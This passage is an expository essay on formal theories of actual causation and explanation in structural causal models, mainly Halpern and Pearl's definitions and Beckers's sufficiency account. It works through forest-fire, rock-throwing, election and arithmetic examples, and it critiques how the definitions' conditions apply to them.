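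Suzy's throw qualifies as a cause with W empty and N running through SH. If she doesn't throw, nothing along that route guarantees the shattering. Billy's throw is strongly sufficient only when combined with ST = 1 or SH = 1, and either of those is strongly sufficient without his throw. In the wet forest, the lightning qualifies as a cause with the match in W. In the dry forest, it qualifies with W empty, so the lightning and the match are each a cause on their own, as under the updated definition.

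The other notions do worse. Direct sufficiency would allow only variables in the effect's own equation to be causes, which excludes Suzy's throw. Weak sufficiency counts Billy's throw as a cause, because his throwing guarantees the shattering in every context and his not throwing doesn't. Beckers also proves that using weak sufficiency in the actual context alone yields Halpern's modified definition, and he takes this to show that the modified definition, unlike its two predecessors, captures the NESS idea. It does so only in a formal sense, because every set of actual events is weakly sufficient, in the actual context, for everything that happened, so the sufficiency half of the test rules nothing out.

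Strong sufficiency also avoids the problem of the cancelled election. Beckers uses models in which an exogenous variable only sets the value of an endogenous variable. The weather then becomes endogenous, so a sufficient set can include "the day was fine" along with the votes. He proves that in such models his definition of cause gives the same results whether it requires strong sufficiency in every context or only in the actual one.

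Beckers's best argument for his definition extends the story of the prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. In his version, both guns fire. If B decides for himself whether to shoot, the updated definition counts A's loading as a cause, and the modified definition counts it as part of a cause. If B instead shoots exactly when C does, neither definition counts the loading as a cause or part of one, because stopping C would also stop B, even though A still loaded a gun that was fired at the prisoner. Beckers's definition counts the loading as a cause in both cases, because the loading and B's shooting are together sufficient for the death, and B's shooting alone is not.

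Definitions based on sufficient sets can also count too many things as causes. In *Productive Actual Causation*, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) consider a switch that sends current through one of two circuits, either of which lights the same lamp. They object that under Beckers's other definition, counterfactual NESS, a switch always belongs to some sufficient set and so always counts as a cause of the light. The definition above also makes the switch a cause, since the switch's actual position is strongly sufficient for the light along the first circuit and the other position is not. Anyone who accepts Halpern and Pearl's verdict on the railway with two track variables will not object to this result, because the structure is the same.

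### Two meanings of "sufficient cause"

The phrase "sufficient cause" means different things in Halpern's earlier and later work. In Part II of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl call X = x a sufficient cause of φ in a context if it satisfies AC1 and AC2 but not necessarily AC3. "Sufficient" here means only that the candidate contains enough to pass the test for a cause, and it may contain more. For example, dropping a match and sneezing is a sufficient cause of the fire. Every actual cause is also a sufficient cause in this sense, including the match in the wet forest, which was not enough to burn anything.

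Section 2.6 of Halpern's 2016 book uses the phrase for something much closer to its ordinary meaning. X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in context u if

- SC1. X = x and φ are both true in u;
- SC2. some conjunct of X = x is part of an actual cause of φ in u;
- SC3. [X←x]φ is true in every context u′ of the model; and
- SC4. no smaller part of X = x satisfies the first three conditions.

SC3 is Beckers's weak sufficiency. Billy's throw satisfies SC3 but is not a sufficient cause, because it fails SC2. SC4 removes the sneeze. The table compares the two meanings in context (1,1) and lists the actual causes under the modified definition.

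| Candidate | Actual cause (modified) | Sufficient cause, 2005 | Sufficient cause, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive: match | Part of a cause | Yes | Yes |
| Disjunctive: match and sneeze | No | Yes | No |
| Disjunctive: match and lightning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conjunctive: match | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conjunctive: match and lightning | No | Yes | Yes |

(The 2005 column uses the updated version of AC2, which was current at the time.) In each forest, either the modified definition's actual cause is a single flame and the 2016 sufficient cause is the pair, or the reverse.

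SC3 ranges over contexts, while AC2(c) ranges over settings of W within one context. Requiring sufficiency in every context may still be more than Halpern wants, since no combination of votes in the election example would then be a sufficient cause of Mr B's victory. Ding, Manoorkar and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Kripke Models*, argue that his underlying idea concerns only *nearby* contexts, which an ordinary causal model cannot identify. They add a set of possible worlds and an accessibility relation between them, so that a sufficient cause has to bring about its effect only in the accessible worlds.

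A person's epistemic state, K, also restricts the contexts, but to those consistent with what that person knows. So for someone who already knew about the lightning, a dropped match could guarantee the fire in the wet forest, even though the match is not a sufficient cause in the 2016 sense.

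## The first definition of explanation: a cause in every context where it is true

Explanation depends on K because people who ask "why?" are missing different facts. Gärdenfors (1980), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, argued that whether some sentences explain a fact depends partly on what the person asking already believes. In Mr. Johansson's case, a close friend who knows where he worked needs to hear only about the danger of asbestos (in the example, 70% of people who work with it develop lung cancer). Someone who knows neither fact needs to hear both.

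Gärdenfors turned this into a test based on probability. The first step is to remove the explanandum, E, from the person's beliefs while keeping as many of the others as possible. X explains E if learning X would then make E more probable and the person is not already certain of X.

Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, show that this test accepts too many explanations. "Johansson has lung cancer and this coin landed heads" makes it certain that he has lung cancer, so it counts as the best possible explanation of his illness. The test also accepts a symptom as an explanation of the disease that produces it. Chajewska and Halpern point out that a symptom can explain why a doctor *believes* that a patient has the disease, but not why the patient has it.

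The test also leaves out good explanations. *Artificial explanations* (Páez, 2008) describes an old sailor who had watched the tides follow the moon for so long that he was almost certain today's tide would rise at noon. He can still wonder why it did, and Newton's law of gravitation would help him understand without making him any more certain.

Halpern and Pearl keep the epistemic state but replace the rise in probability with actual causation. A flagpole's height can then explain the length of its shadow but not the reverse, because changing the shadow would not change the pole's height.

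### The four conditions

Halpern and Pearl first presented their definition at a conference in 2001 and published the journal version in 2005. In the basic form of the definition, the person knows the causal model M and is unsure only about the context, so K is a set of contexts. X = x is an explanation of φ relative to K if four conditions hold.

- EX1. φ is true in every context in K.
- EX2. X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in every context in K where X = x is true.
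- EX3. X is minimal, which means that no smaller part of X = x satisfies EX2.
- EX4. X = x is false in at least one context in K and true in at least one other.

EX1 excludes explanations of things the person still doubts. Someone who asks why the forest burned takes it as settled that it did.

EX4 excludes what the person already knows or has already ruled out. EX3 excludes unnecessary details such as the arsonist's sneeze. In *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2013) explain that EX3 requires K to contain, for every smaller part of the explanation, a context in which that part is true but is not a sufficient cause.

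EX3 and EX4 together also deal with the coin example. Under the 2005 definition, every fact is trivially a cause of itself, so "the forest burned and the coin landed heads" satisfies EX2. It fails EX3 because "the forest burned" satisfies EX2 on its own. "The forest burned" fails EX4 because the person already knows it.

EX2, the main condition, requires the candidate to be a sufficient cause in every context where it is true. "Sufficient cause" has its 2005 meaning here, so the candidate need not guarantee its effect. Eiter and Lukasiewicz use the less misleading name "weak cause".

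"The lightning caused the fire" is a claim about one context, and one witness in that context makes it true. For the lightning to explain the fire, EX2 requires a witness in every context in K where lightning struck. That is, in each of these contexts, there must be some structural contingency under which the fire depends on the lightning. The contingency can differ from one context to the next.

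### Lightning, a match and a campfire

To see EX2 at work, we can add an unattended campfire to the two forests. Let C = 1 if there is a campfire, which can burn the forest by itself whether the wood is wet or dry:

Wet forest: FF = max(min(L, MD), C)  
Dry forest: FF = max(L, MD, C)

Someone knows that the forest burned and considers three contexts (L, MD, C) possible: (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,1,0). In either forest, a fire occurs in all three contexts, so EX1 holds. In the table, "cause" means a sufficient cause in the 2005 sense.

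| Forest and candidate | (1,0,1) | (0,1,1) | (1,1,0) | Explains the fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet: L = 1 | True, not a cause | False | Cause | No (EX2) |
| Wet: MD = 1 | False | True, not a cause | Cause | No (EX2) |
| Wet: L = 1 ∧ MD = 1 | False | False | Cause | Yes |
| Wet: C = 1 | Cause | Cause | False | Yes |
| Dry: L = 1 | Cause | False | Cause | Yes |
| Dry: MD = 1 | False | Cause | Cause | Yes |
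| Dry: L = 1 ∧ MD = 1 | False | False | Cause | No (EX3) |
| Dry: C = 1 | Cause | Cause | False | Yes |

In the first row, (1,0,1), lightning strikes wet wood, nobody drops a match, and the campfire burns the forest. The case has the same structure as the prisoner who dies from C's shot after A has loaded a gun that B never fires. To make the fire depend on the lightning, we have to add a match and put out the campfire. But AC2(b) also requires the forest to burn when lightning strikes and we make only some of those changes, and it doesn't burn if we put out the campfire without adding the match. The lightning is therefore not a cause in (1,0,1), so it cannot explain the fire by itself. For the same reason, the match is not a cause in (0,1,1).

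The lightning and the match are present together only in (1,1,0), where the forest would not have burned without them. Neither explains the fire alone, so the pair also satisfies EX3. The campfire is a second explanation, because in each context where it burns, the forest would have survived without it.

In the dry forest, the lightning is a cause in every context where it strikes, but the witness differs between contexts. In (1,0,1) we hold C at 0, and in (1,1,0) we hold MD at 0. Similar arguments apply to the match and the campfire, so each of the three explains the fire on its own. Citing both the lightning and the match is now more than necessary.

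In this example, an explanation can be a pair of events even though each cause is a single event. Halpern and Pearl treat this as a general difference between explanations and causes, citing a proof that actual causes are always single events. Halpern later showed that the proof works for the 2001 definition of cause but not for the 2005 one. Causes are still single events in most of the standard examples, where the candidate causes don't depend on other variables.

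The example also depends on the 2005 repair to AC2(b). Under the 2001 version, the lightning is a cause in (1,0,1), so the lightning alone would explain the wet forest's fire, and the pair would fail EX3. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) describes the repair as stopping W from concealing other causes of the effect. In this example, the concealed cause is the campfire.

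Halpern and Pearl say that EX2 could use another definition of cause from the same framework. However, under Halpern's modified definition, with no other adjustment, the lightning is not a cause by itself in context (1,0,1) of the dry forest, because the campfire has to stay at its actual value. The lightning and the match would then explain the fire only as a pair, as in the wet forest, and the example would no longer show the intended contrast between the two forests.

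EX2 also does not require that the lightning be enough by itself. Suppose K contains only (1,1,0) and (0,0,1), so there was either lightning and a match but no campfire, or only a campfire. In the wet forest, L = 1 then explains the fire. It is true only in (1,1,0), where it is a cause, and anyone with this K who learns of the lightning can infer the match. EX2 excluded the lightning earlier because K included a context in which lightning struck but did not cause a fire. The 2016 revision, which *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) describes as slightly different from the 2005 definition, also requires that the outcome follow from the explanation.

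### The rain that delayed a fire

An example from Bennett's *Event-causation* (1987) shows how much the exact wording of the explanandum matters. Heavy rain falls in April, electrical storms follow in May and June, and the forest burns in June. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May. Bennett found it unacceptable to say that the rain caused the fire, because the rain only delayed a fire.

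Halpern and Pearl agree that the rain did not cause the fire, but count it as a cause of the *June* fire. Their model has one variable for the April rain, one for the months with storms, and a variable F that is 0 for no fire, 1 for a fire in May and 2 for a fire in June. The June fire is F = 2, and a fire in either month is F = 1 ∨ F = 2, where ∨ means "or".

Now take someone who knows that the forest burned in June and considers three contexts possible:

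- rain in April, and a storm in June only;
- rain in April, and storms in both months;
- no rain, and a storm in June only.

Relative to this K, the rain explains the June fire. If there were storms in both months, then without the rain the forest would have burned in May. If the only storm was in June, removing the rain changes nothing. But under AC2 we can set storms to occur in both months, and the date of the fire then depends on the rain.

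The rain does not explain the fire as such. Removing the rain never prevents a fire, whatever storms we put into the model, so the rain is not a cause of a fire in any context. The storms explain both.

Halpern and Pearl's verdict on the fire as such seems right, and it answers Bennett. Their verdict on the June fire is less secure. In the context with a storm in June only, there was no May storm for the rain to protect the forest from, so it is odd to call the rain a cause of anything that happened in June. Under the modified definition, the rain is not a cause in that context, because that definition keeps the storms at their actual setting. If EX2 used the modified definition, the rain would not explain even the June fire to this person.

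### What someone already knows, and what nobody can explain

Someone who already knows that lightning struck the wet forest needs to hear only about the match. K then contains only (1,0,1) and (1,1,0), so the lightning fails EX4. The lightning and the match together fail EX3 because the match alone satisfies EX2.

When someone knows all the relevant facts, K has only one member, so nothing can satisfy EX4. Halpern and Pearl admit that this seems to conflict with how people talk. Someone who discovers a fact may well say "Aha! That explains it", even though they now know the fact. Halpern and Pearl answer that the fact is an explanation relative to what the person knew before discovering it.

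Páez criticises the matching clause in Gärdenfors's account, and the criticism applies equally to EX4. Páez argues that it would be more accurate to say that someone who already knows the cause already has the explanation than to say that there isn't one. Halpern and Pearl can accept this by using the K from before the person learned the cause. Páez's second point is harder to answer. Scientists have sometimes explained a familiar fact by working out unforeseen consequences of theories they already accepted. They learned no new fact that would have ruled out a context. Instead, they did a difficult derivation, which can't be represented in a model that assumes people already know everything that follows from the equations.

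Other events have no explanation because every candidate except the event itself fails EX2. Halpern and Pearl's example is a television with sound but no picture. Let T = 1 if the picture tube works, let P = 1 if there is a picture, and let the exogenous variable U₁ represent mysterious faults. If U₁ = 0, then P = T, and if U₁ = 1, the screen is blank whether or not the tube works. The screen is blank in three contexts: only the tube is broken, only a mysterious fault occurs, or both. When both occur, fixing the tube would not restore the picture, so T = 0 is not a cause in that context and fails EX2. P = 0 is a cause of itself but fails EX4. There are no other endogenous variables, so the blank screen has no explanation, although the broken tube can still be a partial explanation.

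We can instead give the mysterious fault its own endogenous variable, I, with the equation I = U₁. I = 1 then explains the blank screen, because it is a cause of it wherever it is true. The broken tube now explains it too, because we can hold I at 0. Halpern and Pearl compare this to how people have introduced gods to account for otherwise inexplicable phenomena, and how medicine names clusters of symptoms so that the names can serve as explanations. They present it as a common practice, but it is also a weakness in the definition, because the new explanation is only a name if nobody can say what intervening on I would involve.

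EX1 to EX4 do not require an explanation to be true. In the wet forest, "lightning and a match" and "a campfire" both explain the fire relative to the same K, though no context in K makes both true. Halpern and Pearl note that one can add the actual context, u, and require X = x to be true in it. If u is (1,1,0), the campfire is no longer an explanation. One can also require u to belong to K, so that K represents what the person knows and not merely what they believe. Halpern and Pearl leave both requirements optional and say that the first would have no significant effect on their discussion. Páez observes that nearly every philosophical account requires an explanation to be true, or at least that people accept it as true. Leaving truth optional makes sense when listing the answers that would satisfy a listener, but a person who gives one of those answers needs it to be true.

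### Why "either A or B" does not count

The definition allows an explanandum to be a disjunction, like "a fire in May or June", but not an explanation. Actual causes can't be disjunctions either, and Halpern and Pearl think little is lost by this, because once all the facts are known, "A or B caused it" can only mean that A caused it or that B did. They are less comfortable about ruling out disjunctive explanations, since someone who doesn't know which was responsible can sensibly say that something happened because of A or B.

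Halpern and Pearl have two reasons for banning disjunctive explanations. Suppose a fire had one of three causes, two arsonists acting together, lightning or a campfire, and K has a context for each. "It was the arsonists, the lightning or the campfire" is true in every context, so it fails EX4, but a disjunction of any two of them passes. If we add explosions and spontaneous combustion to the list, a disjunction of four causes passes and only the disjunction of all five fails. They call this distinction artificial. They also found no reasonable way to restate EX3 for disjunctions, because removing part of a disjunction makes the claim stronger, whereas removing part of a conjunction makes it weaker.

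They suggest changing the model instead. If "there was an arsonist" should explain the fire without identifying the arsonist, the modeller can replace the two match variables with a single variable ML, which is 1 if at least one arsonist drops a match. ML = 1 is then an ordinary explanation.

Chajewska and Halpern use an example to show what this leaves open. Someone picks one of four coins at random, the first two biased towards heads and the other two towards tails, and tosses three heads in a row. "It was the first or second coin" is a good explanation, but "it was the first, second or third coin" is not. Adding a variable for the type of coin would allow the good explanation and exclude the bad one, but Chajewska and Halpern say they have no principled way to decide when to add such a variable.

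### Explanations that include causal laws

The conditions so far assume that the person knows the equations. Johansson's friend does not, and needs to learn how asbestos affects the lungs. In the general form of the definition, K contains pairs of a model and a context, and an explanation is also a pair, (ψ, X = x). The formula ψ gives causal information, such as "prayers do not cause fires", and rules out any model in which it is not true in every context. X = x states particular facts, as before.

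EX2 now requires X = x to be a sufficient cause of φ in every pair in K that fits both parts of the explanation. EX3 also applies to both parts, so an explanation should not include more causal information than necessary. If the person considers only one model possible, ψ can be trivially true, and the definition reduces to the basic one.

The campfire example shows how the two parts can substitute for each other. Suppose someone doesn't know whether the wood was wet or dry and considers the same three contexts possible in each case, so K has six members. "Lightning struck" is not an explanation, because lightning alone doesn't start a fire in the wet forest. Let ψ be [L←1](FF = 1), which means that lightning is enough to start a fire. This is true in every context of the dry model but not in every context of the wet one, so (ψ, L = 1) is an explanation. In ordinary language, the wood was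 dry enough for lightning alone to burn it, and lightning struck. "Lightning struck and someone dropped a match" is also an explanation, and it needs no causal information, because the pair is a sufficient cause in both forests.

The causal information can also be statistical. If a model assigns probabilities to its contexts, ψ can be a statement such as "with probability 0.9, working with asbestos causes lung cancer". Chajewska and Halpern argue that Gärdenfors's 70% figure explains Johansson's illness only because people take it to describe a causal link. A similar statistic linking falling barometers to storms would not explain a storm.

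Halpern and Pearl's general definition, as stated, does not quite cover Johansson's friend, however, because EX4 still requires X = x to be false somewhere in K. The friend knows about the job, so "he worked with asbestos" is true throughout K. It therefore cannot be the factual part of an explanation, however much the friend would learn about asbestos from ψ. Chajewska and Halpern's definition avoids this problem by requiring only that the person be uncertain about the causal information and the facts together. With the same change to EX4, the friend could get an explanation by learning only what asbestos does.

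## The revised definition: the outcome must follow in every context

Under the 2005 definition, lightning sometimes counts as an explanation of a fire it could not have started by itself. This happens in the wet forest for someone who considers only two contexts possible, one with lightning and a match but no campfire, and one with only a campfire. The revised definition in Halpern's 2016 book also requires the fire to follow from the explanation in every context the person considers possible, including any where nothing burned.

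### The clauses and what changed

In Halpern's 2025 restatement of the definition, X = x is an explanation of φ relative to K, a set of model-context pairs, if four conditions hold.

- EX1(a). In every pair in K where X = x and φ are both true, at least one conjunct of X = x is part of an actual cause of φ.
- EX1(b). [X←x]φ is true in every pair in K.
- EX2. X is minimal, which means that no smaller part of X = x satisfies both EX1(a) and EX1(b).
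- EX3. X = x and φ are both true in at least one pair in K.

The explanation is *nontrivial* if it also satisfies a fifth.

- EX4. X = x is false in at least one pair in K where φ is true.

"Actual cause" now has the meaning that the modified definition gives it. Compared with the 2005 clauses, the changes are these:

- K may contain contexts in which φ is false, because the old requirement that φ be true throughout K is gone.
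- The explanation must guarantee φ throughout K. EX1(b) is new, and Halpern calls it the key part of the definition.
- Where the explanation and φ are both true, the explanation needs to include only part of an actual cause. In 2005 it had to include a whole one.
- An explanation that the person could already infer from φ still counts as an explanation, though a trivial one.

McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, suppose that Halpern revised the definition because the original gave counterintuitive results in many standard examples. The wet forest with a campfire may be one such example. With only the two contexts above in K, EX1(b) changes nothing. If lightning had struck in the context with only a campfire, the forest would still have burned, so the lightning still explains the fire. But suppose K also contains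 a context with no flame of any kind. Lightning alone would not burn the wet wood there, so it fails EX1(b), and the lightning explains the fire only together with the match. The campfire remains a second explanation. The old clause about causes would not have given this stricter result even with the added context, because it applied only where lightning struck.

Without the change from a whole cause to part of one, the switch to the modified definition of cause would have stopped the lightning from explaining the dry forest's fire by itself. The revised definition, which includes this change, agrees with every verdict in the earlier campfire table.

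### The two forests compared

Halpern applies the clauses to the original fire models, which have no campfire, for someone who considers all four contexts possible. The table lists the causes of the fire under the modified definition and the result of each intervention.

| Forest and context (L, MD) | FF | Actual causes of the fire | FF after L←1 | FF after MD←1 | FF after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
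| Conjunctive (0,0) | 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Conjunctive (1,0) | 0 | None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Conjunctive (0,1) | 0 | None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conjunctive (1,1) | 1 | L = 1; MD = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disjunctive (0,0) | 0 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disjunctive (1,0) | 1 | L = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disjunctive (0,1) | 1 | MD = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disjunctive (1,1) | 1 | L = 1 ∧ MD = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A candidate satisfies EX1(b) for a forest if its column contains only 1s in that forest's four rows. In the conjunctive model, only the pair satisfies it. In the disjunctive model, each flame satisfies it alone, so EX2 excludes the pair. The causes in context (1,1) are reversed, with each flame a cause in the conjunctive model and only the pair a cause in the disjunctive model.

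| Candidate | Conjunctive: cause in (1,1)? | Conjunctive: explains? | Disjunctive: cause in (1,1)? | Disjunctive: explains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | Yes | No (EX1(b)) | Only part of one | Yes |
| MD = 1 | Yes | No (EX1(b)) | Only part of one | Yes |
| L = 1 ∧ MD = 1 | No (AC3) | Yes | Yes | No (EX2) |

The verdicts reverse because the modified definition of cause identifies what must change to undo the effect, while EX1(b) identifies what must be in place to produce it.

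The dry-forest half of the reversal depends on that definition of cause. Under the updated definition, the lightning and the match are each both a cause and an explanation of the fire there. In the wet forest, a single flame is a cause but not an explanation under either definition.

In the wet forest, the lightning and the match together are a trivial explanation under EX4, because the fire alone already shows that both occurred. "The forest burned" is also a trivial explanation of the fire. It satisfies EX1 to EX3 because it is a cause of itself, guarantees itself, and has no smaller part. EX4 excluded such explanations when it was compulsory, but it is now optional. If the model includes a possible campfire, the lightning and the match become a nontrivial explanation, while "the forest burned" remains trivial.

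If a person already knows that lightning struck the wet forest, K contains only (1,0) and (1,1), and the match alone is a trivial explanation. The lightning and the match together fail EX2, and the lightning alone fails EX1(b) because nothing burns in (1,0).

In the dry forest, the same knowledge leads to an odder result. The known lightning satisfies EX1 to EX3, but it is trivial because it is true throughout K. The match is a *nontrivial* explanation, since it is part of the cause in (1,1) and absent in (1,0), where the forest also burns. This person could already tell from the lightning that the forest would burn and didn't need to learn about the match, but EX4 only requires an explanation to be new to them.

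Someone who doesn't know whether the wood was wet or dry has eight pairs in K, four for each model. Neither flame alone guarantees a fire in the wet forest, so only the two flames together explain the fire, even if the wood was dry. This time the explanation is nontrivial, because a dry forest could have burned with one flame.

### Where the new requirement can fail

EX1(b) applies to every pair in K, but it holds automatically wherever X = x and φ are already true. If X already has the value x, the actual values of the variables still satisfy every equation after the intervention X←x. A model without feedback loops has only one solution, so the intervention changes no values, and [X←x]φ is true exactly when φ is.

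By the same argument, EX1(b) fails in every context where X = x is true and φ is false. So φ is true in every context in K where the explanation is true, and a person who learned the explanation could infer φ. This rules out the lightning as an explanation for the person who knew that it had struck the wet forest, because in (1,0) there is lightning but no fire.

In the remaining contexts, X = x is false, so a person who heard the explanation would discard them. EX1(b) still requires that φ would have been true in these contexts if X had been set to x, which is more than the person needs to infer φ from the explanation.

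The two definitions give different results for a staircase light that has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. Let A = 1 when the upstairs switch is up and B = 1 when the downstairs switch is up. Suppose someone sees that the light is on but not how the switches are set, so K contains the contexts (A, B) = (1,0) and (0,1). Under the 2005 definition, A = 1 explains the light because it is true only in (1,0) and is a cause there. Under the revised definition, A = 1 is not an explanation, because setting it in (0,1) would put both switches up and turn the light off. The explanation has to be A = 1 ∧ B = 0.

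Yet anyone in this position who hears that the upstairs switch is up can work out that the downstairs one is down. The longer answer gives them no further information about the switches, but it does specify a combination that would turn the light on from any starting position. Whether an explanation should have to specify such a combination is a separate question from whether the listener can infer the outcome.

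### Every context in K, or every setting of the other variables

When an intervention sets L or MD, requiring the fire to follow in all four contexts of the fire models is the same as requiring it for both values of the other variable. The context sets L and MD independently, and K contains every combination. After L←1, the contexts in K differ only in whether the match falls, so one could get the same result by staying in one context and setting MD to 0 and then to 1.

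This equivalence holds more generally if

- the context affects φ, once X is set, only through the other variables in question;
- the intervention on X leaves those variables alone; and
- K contains a context for every combination of their values.

If any of these conditions fails, the two requirements can give different results. For the person who knew about the lightning in the wet forest, every context in K includes lightning, so EX1(b) doesn't test whether the match could start a fire without it. Under strong causation, a possible call to the fire brigade changed what counted as a cause, even though nobody made the call. Such a call matters under EX1(b) only if the listener has not ruled it out.

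In the railway model with two track variables, intervening on X to flip the switch also puts the right-hand track in use (RT = 1), so the train arrives in every context. If we then set RT to 0, neither track carries the train and it doesn't arrive. No context produces this combination, so it doesn't affect whether EX1(b) holds, however large K is.

K can also be the more demanding of the two. In the dry forest, lightning starts a fire whether MD is 0 or 1. For someone who thinks the wood may have been wet, K also contains the conjunctive model, in which lightning alone does not start a fire. Changing MD in the dry-forest model cannot represent that doubt, because the doubt is about the model's equation.

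EX1(b) also resembles SC3, the corresponding condition for sufficient causes in the 2016 sense, but it covers only the contexts in K. Explanation therefore doesn't need the measure of nearness that Ding and colleagues wanted to add for sufficient causes. In the example of the election that bad weather could have cancelled, if someone knows the weather was fine, K contains no contexts where the election is cancelled, so enough votes for Mr B can explain his victory.

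K still leaves the question of nearness open, however, because K depends on what a person knows, while nearness is supposed to depend on how the world is. Bad weather might have been a remote possibility that day even if this person can't rule it out.

### When either throw is enough but neither explains

Guaranteeing the outcome is not enough for an explanation either. Halpern and Pass show this with a version of the rock-throwing story in which either child's rock may arrive first. The context determines who throws and, if both do, whose rock hits first or whether they hit together. In every context, a single hit is enough to break the bottle.

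Take someone who knows that the bottle broke and that Suzy threw, but not whether Billy threw or, if he did, whose rock arrived first. K contains three contexts:

| Context | Throw that is an actual cause | Bottle after ST←1 | Bottle after BT←1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both throw, Suzy's rock arrives first | Suzy's | Shatters | Shatters |
| Both throw, Billy's rock arrives first | Billy's | Shatters | Shatters |
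| Only Suzy throws | Suzy's | Shatters | Shatters |

Each throw satisfies EX1(b) but fails EX1(a). Suzy's throw is not part of a cause in the context where Billy's rock arrives first, and Billy's throw is not part of a cause in the context where Suzy's rock arrives first, as in the original story.

The two throws together satisfy EX1(a). Both children throw in the first two contexts, and a different throw is a cause in each. Neither throw satisfies EX1(a) alone, so the pair is minimal. The explanation is nontrivial because of the third context, where the bottle broke although Billy didn't throw. Without that context, the person would already know that both children threw, and the explanation would be trivial.

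The listener learns from this explanation that the bottle was bound to break but still doesn't know who broke it. EX1(a) requires the explanation to contain a cause in each context, but the listener need not be able to tell which part is the cause. If the model includes the variable SH, someone who wants to know that can be given another explanation, "Suzy's rock hit the bottle." This is a cause wherever it is true, it guarantees the shattering, and the listener didn't already know it. It is nontrivial even for someone who knew that both children had thrown.

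Whether one throw can explain the shattering depends on what the person knows about the order in which the rocks arrive. Suppose they know that Suzy's rock arrives first whenever both children throw, but they don't know who threw. Suzy's throw then explains the shattering by itself, because it is a cause in every context where she throws. Billy's throw still doesn't, although it would also have been enough to break the bottle. If the person knows that the rocks would arrive together, the case has the same structure as the dry forest example, and Halpern and Pass count each throw as an explanation.

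### Explaining a fact of arithmetic

Someone might ask why 4373 is the sum of two squares. One answer is that 4373 = 62² + 23². Another is that 4373 is a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. By Fermat's two-squares theorem, an odd prime is the sum of two squares exactly when it leaves that remainder.

Neither answer seems to fit a definition based on what a person considers possible, because 4373 is prime in every possible situation. If K contained only mathematically possible models, every mathematical fact would be true throughout K, and no explanation of 4373 could satisfy EX4. Halpern therefore lets K contain *impossible* possible worlds, which logicians have long used to describe people who don't know everything that follows from what they know. Someone who hasn't checked whether 4373 is prime can then consider a world in which it is not.

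The same idea helps with Páez's point about scientists who explain a familiar fact by working out consequences of theories they already accept. They can rule out an impossible world by derivation, without making a new observation.

Let P = 1 if 4373 is an odd prime, R = 1 if it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and S = 1 if it is the sum of two squares. Halpern assumes that the person knows Fermat's theorem, so S = R whenever P = 1. If P = 0, the theorem doesn't determine S. For example, 25 and 33 both leave a remainder of 1 and neither is prime, but only 25 is a sum of two squares (9 + 16). Halpern represents this uncertainty with two models. When P = 0, S is 0 in model M₁ and 1 in model M₂. The person knows that R = 1, because the remainder is easy to work out, so K contains four pairs, with P = 0 or P = 1 in each model.

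Relative to this K, P = 1 ∧ R = 1 is an explanation.

- EX1(a) holds because R = 1 is a but-for cause wherever P = 1. If a prime left the other possible remainder, 3, it would not be the sum of two squares.
- EX1(b) holds because the theorem holds in both models.
- EX2 holds because neither part is enough. R = 1 fails EX1(b) in M₁ when P = 0. P = 1 fails EX1(a) in M₂, where 4373 would be the sum of two squares even if it were not prime.
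- EX3 holds when P = 1 in either model.
- EX4 holds because of one pair in K, the one in M₂ with P = 0, where S is still 1.

The remainder is part of the explanation even though the person already knew it. In the wet forest, someone who knew of the lightning needed to hear only about the match, because the match was a cause by itself. Here the new fact, that 4373 is prime, is not a cause in M₂, so the explanation must include the known fact to satisfy EX1(a).

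For the other answer, Halpern adds a variable D, which is 1 if 4373 = 62² + 23². In both models, D = 1 guarantees S = 1, and if D = 0, S depends on P and R as before. K now contains every combination of P and D in each model, with R = 1 throughout. Halpern concludes that D = 1 is not an explanation, because it satisfies EX1(b) but fails EX1(a). It fails EX1(a), for example, in a pair in M₂ where P, R and D are all 1. Changing D to 0 there leaves S at 1, since 4373 is still a prime with the right remainder, so D = 1 is not a cause of S = 1 in that pair.

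That does not show that D = 1 fails EX1(a) as Halpern states it, because the clause requires only *part* of a cause. In the pair Halpern picks, changing D and R together makes S = 0, but changing either alone does not, so D = 1 is part of the cause D = 1 ∧ R = 1. The same is true in M₁ when P, R and D are all 1. If D = 1 and P = 0, D = 1 is a but-for cause in M₁. In M₂ it is part of a cause consisting of the values of all three variables. D = 1 therefore satisfies EX1(a) throughout K. It also meets the other conditions, so it is a nontrivial explanation under the clauses as written.

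One could preserve Halpern's verdict by requiring a conjunct to be a cause by itself, but that would exclude the other answer too. When D = 1, neither P = 1 nor R = 1 is a cause alone, since the two squares would still add up to 4373. The requirement would also prevent the lightning from being an explanation of the dry forest's fire relative to all four contexts. The campfire example shows why the two answers must be accepted or rejected together. M₁ has the same equation as the wet forest with a campfire, S = max(D, min(P, R)), where D is the campfire and P and R are the lightning and the match. The campfire explained that fire, and so did the lightning and the match together.

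Billy's throw is therefore the better evidence that sufficiency is not enough. Halpern may still be right that the answer from Fermat's theorem is better than the sum, but supporting that claim would require comparing the two explanations, which EX1(a) does not do. Halpern also compares them by probability, and allows that the sum might be an explanation for people with a different K.

Halpern's other mathematical example is a polynomial f of degree eleven with f(2) = 0. One can explain this by showing that x − 2 is a factor of f, or by substituting 2 for x and adding up the terms. Halpern argues that a person may not see at once that the long sum is the value of f at 2, and so may consider a model in which f(2) = 0 whether or not the sum comes to 0. If f(2) = 0 depends only on whether x − 2 is a factor in that model, the arithmetic is not part of a cause, and here it does fail EX1(a). But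 if the person also doubts that x − 2 is a factor, the arithmetic fails EX1(b) as well, and the example no longer shows a fact that guarantees the outcome without explaining it.

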